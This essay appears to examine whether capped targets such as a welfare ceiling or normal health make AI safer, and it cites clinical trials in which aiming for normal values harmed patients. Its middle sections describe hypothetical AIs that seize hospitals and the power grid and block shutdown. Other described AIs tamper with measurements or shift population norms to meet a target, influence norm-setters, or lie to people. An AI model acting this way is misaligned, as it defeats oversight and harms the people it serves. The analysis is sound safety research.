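Psychological research seems to suggest that welfare has a natural ceiling, which nobody would have to choose. In *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average and the comparison group at 3.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other psychologists came to think that everyone has a set point, a usual level of reported well-being that they return to after good or bad events. After studying twins, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen suggested in 1996 that trying to be happier might be as futile as trying to be taller.

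People do not always return to their earlier level of happiness, however. The accident victims in the 1978 study rated their happiness at only 3.0. Richard Lucas (2007) used surveys that followed people in Germany and Britain for years and found that those who became disabled reported a lasting drop in satisfaction.

Even if everyone always returned to a set point, that set point would not be a moral ceiling. It is only the level at which someone's feelings usually settle, and that level may be bad. If a woman returns to mild misery after every success, nobody would conclude that mild misery is enough for her. The healthy range for blood sugar is different because levels outside it damage the body. Apart from extremes such as mania, there is no comparable reason to think that being happier than usual is bad for people.

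Set points also limit only the methods that don't change them. Growth hormone makes some short children taller, so the comparison with height is less discouraging than it sounds. If an AI's target were reported happiness, and the effects of better houses and longer holidays kept wearing off, the obvious plan would be to change the set points themselves.

### Two policies above the line

A threshold for welfare therefore has to come from somewhere else, and it has drawbacks whatever its source. Suppose a town has a thousand inhabitants, the threshold is 70 on an invented scale, and everyone is now at 50 because the water is bad. An AI can carry out one of two plans. The first cleans the water and brings everyone to 70. The second also rids the town of arthritis and most dementia, and brings everyone to 95. The two plans cost the same, carry the same risks, and have no other effects that anyone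 objects to.

If the AI gets credit for each person's welfare only up to 70, each plan scores 70,000. The second plan is better for every inhabitant by 25 points, but the AI has no reason to prefer it. Any other consideration in its objective, however slight, will decide between them. If the first plan used one kilowatt-hour less electricity and the AI had even a faint preference for saving power, it would choose the first plan and leave the town with arthritis.

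Ben Bradley (2006) sharpened this point in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, arguing that a rule that accepts any good enough result also permits people to prevent good for no reason. Suppose the second plan is under way and will succeed if left alone, but someone sabotages it and substitutes the first. All the inhabitants still end up at 70, which is good enough, so the saboteur has done nothing wrong under the rule. Chappell (2019), in *Willpower Satisficing*, calls this perhaps the greatest problem for satisficing in ethics. Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, reports that it makes the theory look wildly implausible to many philosophers.

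Chappell's remedy is to limit how much willpower morality can demand and require people to do as much good as they can within that limit. This suits humans, who usually have to give something up to help. But it seems to leave an AI without a ceiling, because an AI that finds the second plan no harder than the first would have to choose the second. *When Enough Is Not Enough* proposes that the ratio of good done to burden should be high enough. If both plans are nearly effortless for the AI, both presumably meet that standard, and Bradley's objection applies again.

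The loss is greatest if designers set the threshold at the level of a normal life today. Normal lives include bereavement, back pain and failing memory, and an AI that aimed only at a normal life would do nothing about these or about ageing, whether or not ageing counts as a disease. In 1800 about four in ten children died before the age of five. Parents expected to lose children, and an AI with its ceiling at the normal life of that time would have had no reason to develop a measles vaccine. There is little reason to think that normal life has since become good enough to serve as a ceiling.

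### Three ways to restore the difference

A defender of the ceiling could add a tie-breaking rule like Simon's, under which the AI chooses the best known plan among those that meet the threshold. The AI would then choose the second plan for the town. But the rule applies only to exact ties. Suppose the second plan would leave one man at 69 and bring everybody else to 95. Its capped score is 69,999, which is less than the first plan's 70,000, so the AI chooses the first plan, even though 999 people end up 25 points lower so that one man can be a point higher.

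Crisp could avoid this case, because he gives priority only to benefits that are more than trivial. But he accepts a less extreme one. With a threshold of 25, he would raise one person from 22 to 24 rather than raise any number of others from 26 to 100, provided that two points was more than a trivial gain. He thinks this is less implausible than it looks, because there is a special reason to help the person who is worst off. That may be right if the person is in agony, but it is harder to believe if they are only just short of a good enough life.

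The tie-breaking rule's second drawback is that it brings back the open-ended target. Once everybody in the town is at 70, every further plan meets the threshold, so the AI has to look for the best one. Simon's firms choose only among the options they know about, but a very capable AI would know about a great many.

Alternatively, designers could give welfare above the threshold less weight instead of none. If each point above 70 counts as a tenth of a point, the second plan scores 72,500, far more than the first. It still scores higher if one man has to stay at 69. Bradley's saboteur would now lose 2,500 points by sabotaging the plan, and so has a reason to leave it alone. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a smoother arrangement, in which the extra weight for helping the badly off fades to zero as they approach the threshold.

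But small credits add up. Crisp shows this with a scale on which a person's first step up is worth 100 points, the next 99, and so on down to 1 for the last. Ten people in a wretched state could each rise by 50 steps, which is worth 3,775 points apiece and 37,750 altogether. Or 15,000 people who are already doing very well could each have a really good chocolate, worth 3 points apiece and 45,000 altogether. The chocolates therefore produce the larger total. Crisp takes this as a reason to stop giving such credits any weight against the claims of the badly off. Designers who keep them also give up the stopping point, since more small benefits can always raise the total.

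The third reply is to let people decide what happens above the threshold. The AI cleans the water, tells the inhabitants that it could also get rid of arthritis and dementia, and does so if they agree. This fits Slote's examples, in which people turn things down on their own behalf. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* contrasts two characters, Suzy and Mary. Suzy doesn't much care about getting as much good as she can, so she sometimes takes the good enough option because it gives her what she really wants. Mary does care, but she sometimes takes less because getting more would mean giving up something else that matters to her. An AI that drops the second plan out of respect for the town's refusal is like Mary, and its restraint doesn't come from a ceiling on welfare.

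This seems to be the best of the three replies, but it adds a lot to the original target. An AI that is indifferent to everything above 70 has no reason to mention the second plan, so designers would have to require it to tell people what it could do. They would also have to forbid it from obstructing improvements that people arrange for themselves. Townspeople may disagree, and children not yet born cannot vote. An AI that preferred to do less could also make the second plan sound so unappealing that everyone declined it.

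### Finding a threshold or choosing one

On Boorse's theory, biologists can discover the level of normal functioning, even if Kingma is right that someone must first choose the reference classes. It is much less clear that anyone could discover what level of welfare is enough. The philosopher Richard Arneson has written that he doesn't see how anyone could pick out such a level, even as a broad, thick line. *Justice, Thresholds and Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021) treats this "no-threshold objection" as one of five common objections to sufficiency views.

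Crisp answers Arneson that a creature has enough when an impartial and compassionate spectator would stop feeling compassion for it. This explains why a threshold might matter, but it doesn't locate one. Crisp considers using human needs as the standard, since people might be able to identify them more objectively, but he rejects this because he thinks that in a rich society compassion still favours some help for a poor group whose needs have all been met. He also considers a single level of welfare for every creature. If the level were 5, a contented dog at 3 would have a stronger claim to better biscuits than a thousand people at 6, in considerable pain, would have to relief. Crisp is willing to consider this view seriously, but he offers an alternative in case it seems too counterintuitive. It judges each creature by how well it could have fared, given its own capacities, and by how others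 in certain comparison classes fare. Someone would then have to choose the classes, as with Boorse's theory.

Crisp relies on intuition when he suggests that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being. He admits that it is hard to know whether the spectator would say the same after learning of trillions of beings elsewhere whose lives were far better than the best on Earth. Frankfurt's standard of contentment is easier to apply, because designers could ask people whether they are content. But people can be content with very little. Slote notices this too, and grants that rational moderation requires a reasonable sense of when one has enough. Robert Huseby similarly argues that Shields needs to specify the threshold for the principle of sufficient autonomy, on which people should have enough control over their own lives.

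It therefore seems that people would have to choose a welfare ceiling. The choice need not be arbitrary, since any sensible ceiling is high enough to rule out torture and low enough not to require fine wine. Governments set poverty lines in a similar way, and they revise them as countries grow richer. Designers would likewise have to decide whether to let a welfare ceiling move, just as they would with a standard of health that rises as medicine improves.

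## The case that a ceiling does not restrain a powerful optimizer

Many AI safety researchers doubt that an AI would stop once everybody had reached a ceiling, whether that ceiling is Boorse's normal functioning or a level of welfare that the designers consider enough. They think the danger comes from how hard an agent searches for ways to meet its target, much more than from whether the target has a ceiling.

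### Making success more certain

The best-known argument is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making a million, the AI has only the evidence of its sensors that it has succeeded, and a reasonable agent never treats such evidence as absolute proof. It can always make success slightly more probable by counting again, making spare paperclips or building better instruments. Because nothing else in its goal competes for the resources, it keeps doing these things instead of halting.

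The argument does not show that the AI's extra precautions must be drastic. A commenter on Jobst Heitzig's post *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024) considers an AI with the goal of making a billion paperclips. The AI might eliminate humanity to maximize its odds of success, or it might decide that improving the paperclip business gives it the best odds. The outcome depends on which plans are available and how likely each is to work.

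The same reasoning applies to a health target that scores 1 if everyone in a country is at normal functioning on a certain day, and 0 otherwise. Suppose ordinary care, with clinics, vaccines and clean water, succeeds with probability 0.95, which is far too optimistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that under an extreme plan, the AI takes over the hospitals and the power grid, keeps everybody indoors under observation, and makes sure nobody can switch it off. This plan succeeds with probability 0.9999.

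Since the score is either 1 or 0, each plan's expected score is its probability of success. A maximizer therefore chooses the extreme plan, with an expected score of 0.9999, over the one with 0.95. The ceiling does not affect this choice, because both plans have the same goal and neither can score more than 1.

A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 0.9 chance of success may choose either ordinary care or the extreme plan, depending on which it finds first. Its designers also need to know how likely ordinary care is to succeed. If an epidemic cuts that chance to 0.85, ordinary care no longer meets the threshold, and the satisficer has to take the extreme plan.

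In his post on satisficers, Stuart Armstrong also worries about those that can rewrite their own programs. A maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well in expectation, unless others punished it for being a maximizer. So a satisficer can reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer, which may be the simplest route if the task is hard and the rewriting is easy. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless somebody has carefully banned such moves.

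That conclusion seems a little too strong. A satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer, but it doesn't have to become one. If the first plan it considers is ordinary care, and that is good enough, it can choose that plan. Armstrong's argument does show that nothing in the satisficing rule makes ordinary care the likely result.

### How many targets favour power?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) argues that many kinds of agent tend to gain and keep power. It illustrates this with Pac-Man, the video game character chased through a maze by ghosts. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills him at once, he gets a cherry, or he gets an apple. There are six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 points to these endings.

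A maximizer lets the ghost kill Pac-Man in the two arrangements in which death is worth 10 points, and keeps him alive in the other four. A satisficer that picks at random among the endings worth at least 3 points always keeps him alive in the two arrangements in which death is worth nothing. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both meet that threshold, so he survives half the time. Averaged over the six arrangements, he survives two times in three with either agent, but the satisficer never makes him more likely to die than to live.

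Turner and Tadepalli count staying alive in Pac-Man as a form of power because a living Pac-Man can still reach several endings. They prove similar results for agents that minimize utility, for agents that choose better options with higher probability, and for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. They call a decision rule retargetable if swapping the utilities assigned to outcomes can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

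The results hold only under certain conditions. The outcomes open to an agent that keeps its power must include at least one copy of the outcomes open to an agent that gives it up. In the example, the cherry and the apple are each a copy of death, because swapping either of them with death leaves the same list of three endings. The rule must also be retargetable, which excludes an agent that always does the same thing. "Most" refers to a count of the rearranged versions of a target. The theorem implies that most rearrangements favour staying alive, but not that any particular one does, and designers do not choose a target by shuffling points. Turner and Tadepalli add that the results are not worrying if the AI's aims match human interests, and less worrying if people can retarget only its immediate actions and not the final outcomes.

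An agent with no goal that picked an ending at random would also keep Pac-Man alive two times in three, so "seek power" is a strong phrase for a result that comes partly from counting endings. The theorem also can't establish that an AI given the target of normal functioning would seize the power grid. That depends on facts about hospitals, diseases and power grids, as in the example with 0.95 and 0.9999.

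A ceiling can even weaken an AI's tendency to keep its power. Suppose an AI can reach one outcome by letting people switch it off, and any of four others by staying on. If only one of the five outcomes earns the full score, and each is equally likely to be that one, the AI has to stay on to earn it in four cases out of five. If three of the outcomes earn the full score, the AI has to stay on in only two cases out of five, because being switched off earns the full score in the other three. A target that many outcomes meet therefore gives an AI less reason to keep its power, provided it is sure what its actions will lead to. When it isn't sure, Bostrom's argument applies again.

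### What the ceiling does buy

Bostrom makes an exception for an AI whose goal also penalizes plans with excessively wide effects on the world. A ceiling makes such a penalty much easier to set. In the health example, the extreme plan raises the expected score by only 0.0499, from 0.95 to 0.9999. If designers subtract 0.05 from the score of any extreme plan, this plan scores 0.9499, and the maximizer chooses ordinary care.

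No fixed penalty can rule out extreme plans if the possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the score is total welfare minus a million points for each extreme plan. An extreme plan that adds two million points of welfare still raises the score. Increasing the penalty to a billion only helps until the AI finds a plan that adds two billion. Designers would have to forbid extreme plans outright or make the penalty grow with the gains.

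The penalty of 0.05 only narrowly deters the extreme plan, and only while ordinary care works well. If an epidemic cut the success rate of ordinary care to 0.6, the extreme plan would gain 0.3999, far more than the penalty. But no plan can gain more than 1, so a penalty slightly above 1 would deter every extreme plan, even if ordinary care were certain to fail. The designers can work this out without knowing what plans the AI will discover, which is a real advantage of a bounded score.

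Designers who penalize extreme actions still have to define "extreme". An AI that loses points for taking over the power grid has a reason to look for a plan that gives it nearly the same control but falls just outside the definition. The ceiling limits what the AI can gain from such a plan but does not reduce the gain to zero.

### Meeting a norm by moving it

Health has two further problems as a target. The first is that the norm depends on the population. Suppose some function has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and disease begins two standard deviations below the mean, at 80. A person at 78 counts as diseased. If the mean falls to 95 and the spread stays the same, the cutoff falls to 75, and the same person counts as normal without having improved.

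To achieve this, an AI would have to lower the scores of healthier people while leaving the patients' scores unchanged. It could not harm everyone equally, because the person at 78 would fall to 73 and still be below the new cutoff. Boorse's clause about environmental harms offers some protection, since people the AI had poisoned would count as diseased however common their condition became.

But the AI could also move the cutoff without harming anyone. If it made a small number of athletes far fitter, the mean might rise to 101 and the standard deviation to 12. The cutoff would then be 101 − 24 = 77, and the person at 78 would again count as normal. The AI would have used its resources on athletes and left that person as ill as before.

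Neither trick would work if designers fixed the norm in advance, using figures for a particular year and set of reference classes. But medical tables contain mistakes, and researchers discover functions that nobody had measured, so somebody would need the authority to revise the norm. The AI would have a reason to influence that person. It could also tamper with the tests. If the machine that measures a function added five points to everyone's result, a person whose true score was 75 would meet a fixed cutoff of 80.

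The second problem is that a count of diseased people is zero when there are no people. The score in the earlier example has the same fault. By the usual rules of logic, everyone in a country with no inhabitants is at normal functioning, because nobody there falls short of it. An empty country also earns the point very reliably, since nobody in it can relapse.

Designers could instead list everyone who is alive at the start and treat death as a failure. If the score were all-or-nothing, one fatal accident would fix it at 0 and leave the AI with no reason to help anyone else. Averaging across the list would be better, because in a country of a million people one death would lower the score by only a millionth of a point. Everyone on the list will die eventually, though, so the designers also have to choose a date for the assessment, and the AI has no reason to care what happens to people after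 that date. If children born after the start are left off the list, the AI has no reason to treat them. Adding a point for each healthy child would bring back the incentive to increase births, while subtracting a point for each sick child would reward the AI for preventing their births.

### Healthy people without liberty or truth

Even if designers solved these problems, health would leave out much of what people care about. Boorse defines health as readiness to function, so a prisoner whose legs could carry him ten miles has healthy legs. The extreme plan keeps everyone indoors, but if they exercise, their hearts and muscles may be in better condition than before.

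Long confinement makes many people depressed or anxious, and a health target would count that as ill health if it involved dysfunction. But the AI could treat the symptoms and keep people confined. It could also lie to people whenever the truth might upset them, since believing something false is not a disease. An AI with health as its sole objective would have no reason to let anyone climb mountains, smoke or refuse treatment.

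A welfare target does better here, because on most theories of welfare captivity and deception make a life go worse, either in themselves or because people want to be free and to know the truth. If the theory behind the target is right and the AI's score measures welfare accurately, locking people in will lower the score. Normal functioning is easier to define than welfare partly because it leaves out captivity and deception, but that omission also makes health dangerous as the only target.

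One response is to choose a wider target. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should increase people's power, which they understand as the ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI does not try to guess which goals people actually have. For each possible goal, it estimates the probability *V* that a person could achieve it. It then measures the person's power in bits as

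log₂ (sum of *V* ^ζ over all possible goals),

where ζ is a number greater than 1 that rewards reliability. Someone who could achieve any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. A perfectly healthy prisoner who could achieve only one has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With ζ set at 2, four goals that each have a 50% chance also come to 0 bits, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

The estimates account for what people know and how well they reason, so the AI has a reason to share information. Since no probability exceeds 1, nobody can become a utility monster by caring enormously about one goal. The AI's overall reward is always negative and approaches zero as people gain power, so it is bounded but not satiable. Heitzig and Potham don't rely on this bound for safety. To avoid the risks of optimizing too hard, they have the AI choose better actions with higher probability instead of always choosing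 the best. At one setting, an action valued at −1 would be four times as likely as one valued at −2.

### A theorem about targets with a highest score

The problems discussed so far come from particular defects in a health score. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to show that the problem is much more general. In their model, a designer ranks outcomes by a true reward, but the AI has only a proxy for it, which scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. The AI understands its environment and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

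Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. The first knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second understands the world and maximizes an arbitrary score, so it may rearrange everything to raise that score. They expect the second robot to do much worse, and they call a result catastrophic if its true reward falls below a threshold set between the levels they expect from the two robots.

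Their theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the AI is to reach the threshold. In bits, it is

(1/*p*) × *D*.

For each outcome, there is some probability that a capable AI would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the AI might be in. The highest of these averages is *p*. *D* measures the gap between the threshold and the level the AI would reach with an arbitrary score. More exactly, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between two biased coins. One coin lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability equal to the arbitrary-score level plus half its standard deviation.

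The factor 1/*p* appears because any single good outcome the designer names will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the designer needs about a billion of them to expect that the AI can attain one.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the second coin's probability is 0.001. *D* is then about 4 bits, and if *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many films take up. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, then multiplying by millions or billions. The theorem does not supply these figures, so its practical importance depends heavily on whether they are realistic.

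It also assumes that the AI learns nothing about one outcome from the value of another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. The factor 1/*p* then depends on the group that is easiest to reach. They argue that it may still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. But if "life goes on much as before" were a single group, an AI could reach it with near certainty by doing very little, and the factor would be close to 1.

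The theorem undermines one simple defence of bounded targets, that they have a maximum the AI can reach. It covers proxies that have a highest-ranked outcome, a second-highest, and so on, with ties allowed. A health score that stops at normal functioning can easily fit this description, so a reachable maximum does not by itself exempt a target from the theorem. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages an electricity grid and loses points for outages, so its score can't get any higher once there are none. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

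### Ties

If a thousand plans would all bring everyone to normal functioning for certain, they get the same score, and the AI has no reason to choose one over another. In the model, the AI consults a list, drawn up in advance, of all possible results, each with its probabilities, and picks whichever of the tied results comes first. The order of the list has nothing to do with what the designer wants, so the AI may well choose a result in which everyone in the country is healthy but imprisoned.

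The theorem depends on this assumption about how the AI breaks ties. Suppose a proxy gives every outcome the same score, so that it contains no information about the true reward. Under the model's rule, the AI works to produce the first attainable outcome on the list, as if that were its goal. But suppose it instead picked the first *plan* on a list of plans, and its designers had put the best plan available to an ignorant agent at the top. It would then do as well as the harmless robot and reach the threshold without any information in the proxy, so the theorem fails under this rule.

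The cap on a satiable health target creates a large set of tied outcomes, so designers could tell the AI to choose the most ordinary of the tied plans. An open-ended target creates far fewer ties. But like the tie-breaking rule for welfare, this instruction works only when plans tie exactly, and uncertainty usually prevents that. Ordinary care with a 0.95 probability of meeting the target doesn't tie with the extreme plan at 0.9999. To make them tie, designers would have to treat every probability above some level as good enough, which makes the AI a satisficer with a preference for ordinary plans.

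Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose designers hold an AI close to the best uninformed plans, and some of those plans turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designers can convey, there is some proxy that beats the harmless baseline when optimized to some mild degree. This supports the view that the strength of the search matters most, but it doesn't specify how strong a search to allow. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

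They also point out that training does not reliably produce a system that satisfies the objective its designers wrote down. Because data are finite, a model may learn a pattern that matches the objective only in training. Suppose an AI learns to treat patients who all begin with high blood sugar, and none of its treatments is strong enough to bring anyone below the healthy range. The goals "bring blood sugar into the range" and "lower blood sugar" would then produce identical scores in training. An AI that had learned the second goal would have no ceiling, despite the one in the written objective, and would push blood sugar below the healthy range if given a stronger drug.

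### Agents that do not maximize

Several researchers have concluded that designers should change how an AI chooses as well as what it aims at. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those human officials might propose, ranks the plans by expected score, and picks one at random from the top portion.

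Suppose one in a thousand of the officials' plans is extreme, and the quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth. Even if every extreme plan is in that tenth, the chance of picking one is only one in a hundred, whereas a maximizer would certainly pick an extreme plan if it scored best. But over a hundred independent decisions, the chance of picking at least one extreme plan rises to 63%. The protection also depends on the base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover quantilizers whose base distribution gives every option the same probability, and such a quantilizer has no special tendency to do what people ordinarily do.

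Heitzig goes further and argues that nobody can specify welfare precisely enough for a powerful AI to optimize it safely, so designers should try to prevent any powerful AI from optimizing anything. He thinks quantilizers still optimize, though in a restrained way. In a comment under his post, he says that an AI built on his approach only has to reach its goal with a set probability, which is well below 100%. This is a direct answer to Bostrom, because an AI that has to succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 has no need to make success more certain if ordinary care offers 0.95.

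Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Heitzig, give an algorithm for agents of this kind in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). The user states an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for one or more measures, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any combination, for at most one euro each. At every step, the agent works out which expected totals it can still reach. It chooses a candidate action freely, then mixes in other actions at random so that the expected totals stay within the set.

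An aspiration can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. If the chance that everyone is healthy must be between 0.9 and 0.96, the agent cannot always take the extreme plan, because 0.9999 is too high. This also gives it a reason not to hand the task to a maximizer, which Armstrong's satisficer lacks. But the limits apply to averages. Suppose doing nothing would succeed with probability 0.2. An agent that took the extreme plan 93% of the time and did nothing otherwise would succeed with probability

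0.93 × 0.9999 + 0.07 × 0.2 ≈ 0.944,

which is within the limits. The aspiration alone therefore permits the extreme plan most of the time.

Dima and colleagues rely on further criteria to choose among the permitted actions. An agent might avoid situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable, or it might stay close to a default policy learned by watching people do similar tasks. They advise against maximizing or minimizing any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problem they are trying to avoid. An aspiration can also limit the probability of unwanted events, for instance by requiring that the chance of confining anyone be at most 0.01. Such limits would partly make up for the narrowness of health as a target, but only for harms that somebody had thought to list. The guarantee that the agent will meet its aspiration applies to small, well-understood environments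 in which it knows the probability of every result, so it does not cover a country's health service.

Two commenters on Heitzig's post disagreed. One used the argument about losing trades to claim that the idea of an agent that doesn't maximize is incoherent. Heitzig replied that anyone can describe any program as a maximizer afterwards, by giving one point to whatever it did and none to everything else. He worries about programs that search for the highest score, and such a description doesn't show that a program did this. The other commenter thought that a capable agent with the wrong goals is dangerous whether or not it maximizes, and that a world made one tenth of paperclips would be no better than one made entirely of them. Heitzig answered that people might survive in the first world but not in the second. He considers avoiding optimization necessary for safety but not sufficient.

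He also wrote that he had not yet seen a formal argument that agents which don't maximize would seek power as often as maximizers. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem comes close to such an argument for satisficers that choose at random among good-enough options. It doesn't cover a satisficer that prefers ordinary plans, because such an agent considers more than expected utility.

The result then depends on which plans count as ordinary. For an AI in charge of people's health, the natural default is what doctors and nurses already do. An AI that stayed close to their usual practice would be very unlikely to take over a power grid, but it would also be unlikely to find a cure that none of them would have tried.

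## What restrains doctors: evidence from treating patients to normal values

The fact that doctors don't take over power grids is only limited evidence that health is a safe target for AI, because doctors differ from a powerful optimizer in many other ways. They need their patients' permission, they run short of money, and they disagree with one another. One way to isolate the effect of the target is to look at cases where doctors pushed patients harder than usual towards a normal value for some measurement. Several large randomized trials have tested this, and in some of them the patients whose doctors aimed closer to normal did worse.

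### Three trials in which aiming for normal did harm

People with diabetes are two to five times as likely as others to develop cardiovascular disease, and the risk rises steadily with blood sugar, even at levels too low to count as diabetes. Doctors track long-term blood sugar with a test called HbA1c, which measures the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has sugar attached. According to *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control*, doctors long accepted that HbA1c should be as low as realistically achievable.

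Researchers tested this policy in the ACCORD trial. Hoogwerf (2008), one of the investigators, describes it in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?* The 10,251 participants had type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their average age was 62, and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6%, roughly the level of people without diabetes, in half of the participants and between 7% and 7.9% in the other half. Within a year the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%.

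After about three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the trial's sponsor ended the intensive treatment on the safety monitoring board's recommendation. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, the main report of the trial, gives a hazard ratio of 1.22, meaning that at any given time a patient in the intensive group was about 22% more likely to die. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 1.46, so the data are consistent with an increase in risk of anywhere from 1% to 46%. The intensive group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks (186 against 235), so the treatment seems to have had some of the benefits doctors expected.

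Nobody has established why more of these patients died. The intensive group had more hypoglycaemia, or too little sugar in the blood, but NEJM Journal Watch reports that few of the deaths were attributable to it, and Hoogwerf writes that no particular drug explained them either. In *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) linked the extra deaths to HbA1c levels that stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment, not to low levels. People whose blood sugar resists treatment may be sicker in other ways, though, so this doesn't show that 6% would have been safe for them.

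Blood sugar also rises in many intensive care patients, including those without diabetes. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock et al., 2009) reports the results of NICE-SUGAR, a trial of 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals, most of them in Australia and New Zealand. Doctors aimed for 4.5 to 6.0 millimoles per litre, roughly the normal range, in half the patients and 10.0 or less in the other half. In the second group, they reduced and then stopped insulin if the level fell below 8.0. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5%) in the strict group had died, compared with 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) in the other group. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is one extra death for every 38 patients in the strict group.

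Severe hypoglycaemia, a reading of 2.2 or lower, occurred in 6.8% of the strict group and 0.5% of the other group. *Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* reports that 35.4% of the patients with severe hypoglycaemia died, compared with 23.5% of those who had no hypoglycaemia. But severe illness can also cause hypoglycaemia, so we can't tell from these figures how many deaths it caused. Finfer and colleagues leave open whether the harm came from lower blood sugar, the extra insulin, hypoglycaemia, or something specific to their trial.

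The third trial, CHOIR, concerned anaemia. Damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and the drug epoetin alfa replaces it. In *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006) gave the drug to patients with kidney disease and low haemoglobin. They aimed for 13.5 grams per decilitre, a normal level, in 715 patients and 11.3, which is below normal, in 717. The main outcome was death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for heart failure. It occurred in 125 patients with the higher target and 97 with the lower one, a hazard ratio of 1.34. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

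CHOIR is weaker evidence than NICE-SUGAR. Deaths alone did not differ significantly between the groups. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* notes that some researchers doubt CHOIR's result because a history of high blood pressure and heart surgery was more common in the higher-target group. That group also needed more of the drug, an average of 11,215 units a week instead of 6,276, and *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* says it is still unclear whether the larger doses caused the harm.

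### Trials in which a stricter target helped

Normal values can be good targets for sick people. In contrast to the trials above, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which reported its results in 1993, found that aiming for them helped patients. It involved 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes, most of them young adults. Intensive treatment aimed at near-normal blood sugar and brought HbA1c to about 7%, against about 9% with ordinary treatment. Among patients with no eye damage at the start, it reduced the risk of developing such damage by about three quarters. Severe hypoglycaemia was about three times as common, but few doctors thought this outweighed the benefit. *Brazilian guidelines on prevention of cardiovascular disease in patients with diabetes* reports that in long-term follow-up the intensively treated patients had 57% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular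 deaths.

The stricter target also had better results in SPRINT, a blood pressure trial published in 2015. Its 9,361 participants were at least fifty years old and at high cardiovascular risk, but did not have diabetes. Doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the first of the two figures) below 120, which is normal, in half of them and below 140 in the rest. The investigators ended the treatment early because patients given the stricter target were doing so much better. By then 155 of them had died, compared with 210 in the other group. The stricter target also caused more fainting and kidney injury. ACCORD's investigators had tried the same two blood pressure targets in 4,733 of their patients with diabetes and found that the stricter one did not significantly reduce their main outcome.

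Whether a normal value is a good target therefore depends on the patient and on where treatment starts. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of patients, lowering HbA1c from 9% to 7% prevents ten deaths a year, but the drugs needed cause two. Lowering it further to 6% prevents only one more death, because the first step already prevented most of the damage from high blood sugar, and the stronger drugs required cause four more. Both steps bring patients closer to normal, but the first saves eight lives a year on balance, while the second causes three more deaths than it prevents.

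This can't be the whole explanation, though it fits the DCCT and ACCORD fairly well. In ADVANCE, a similar trial with 11,140 patients, doctors aimed for an HbA1c of 6.5%, close to the level that ACCORD's intensive group reached. Hoogwerf reports that the intensive group in ADVANCE had no more deaths than the other group, with a hazard ratio of 0.93. Since nearly the same level came with extra deaths in only one of the trials, the harm in ACCORD probably had more to do with the patients, how doctors treated them, or chance than with the level itself.

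### What the trials test

In all these trials, the normal value was a proxy for health. Doctors chose it because people with abnormal values tend to become ill or die, but this doesn't mean that correcting the value will make them well. Hoogwerf asks whether sugar itself damages the heart or merely "runs in bad company", since people with high blood sugar often also have high blood pressure and are overweight. To the extent that these other conditions cause the damage, lowering blood sugar won't prevent it. Even where the value itself matters, the treatment can do harm that the proxy doesn't measure. A patient whose HbA1c is 6% counts as a success on that measure even if the drugs have damaged her heart.

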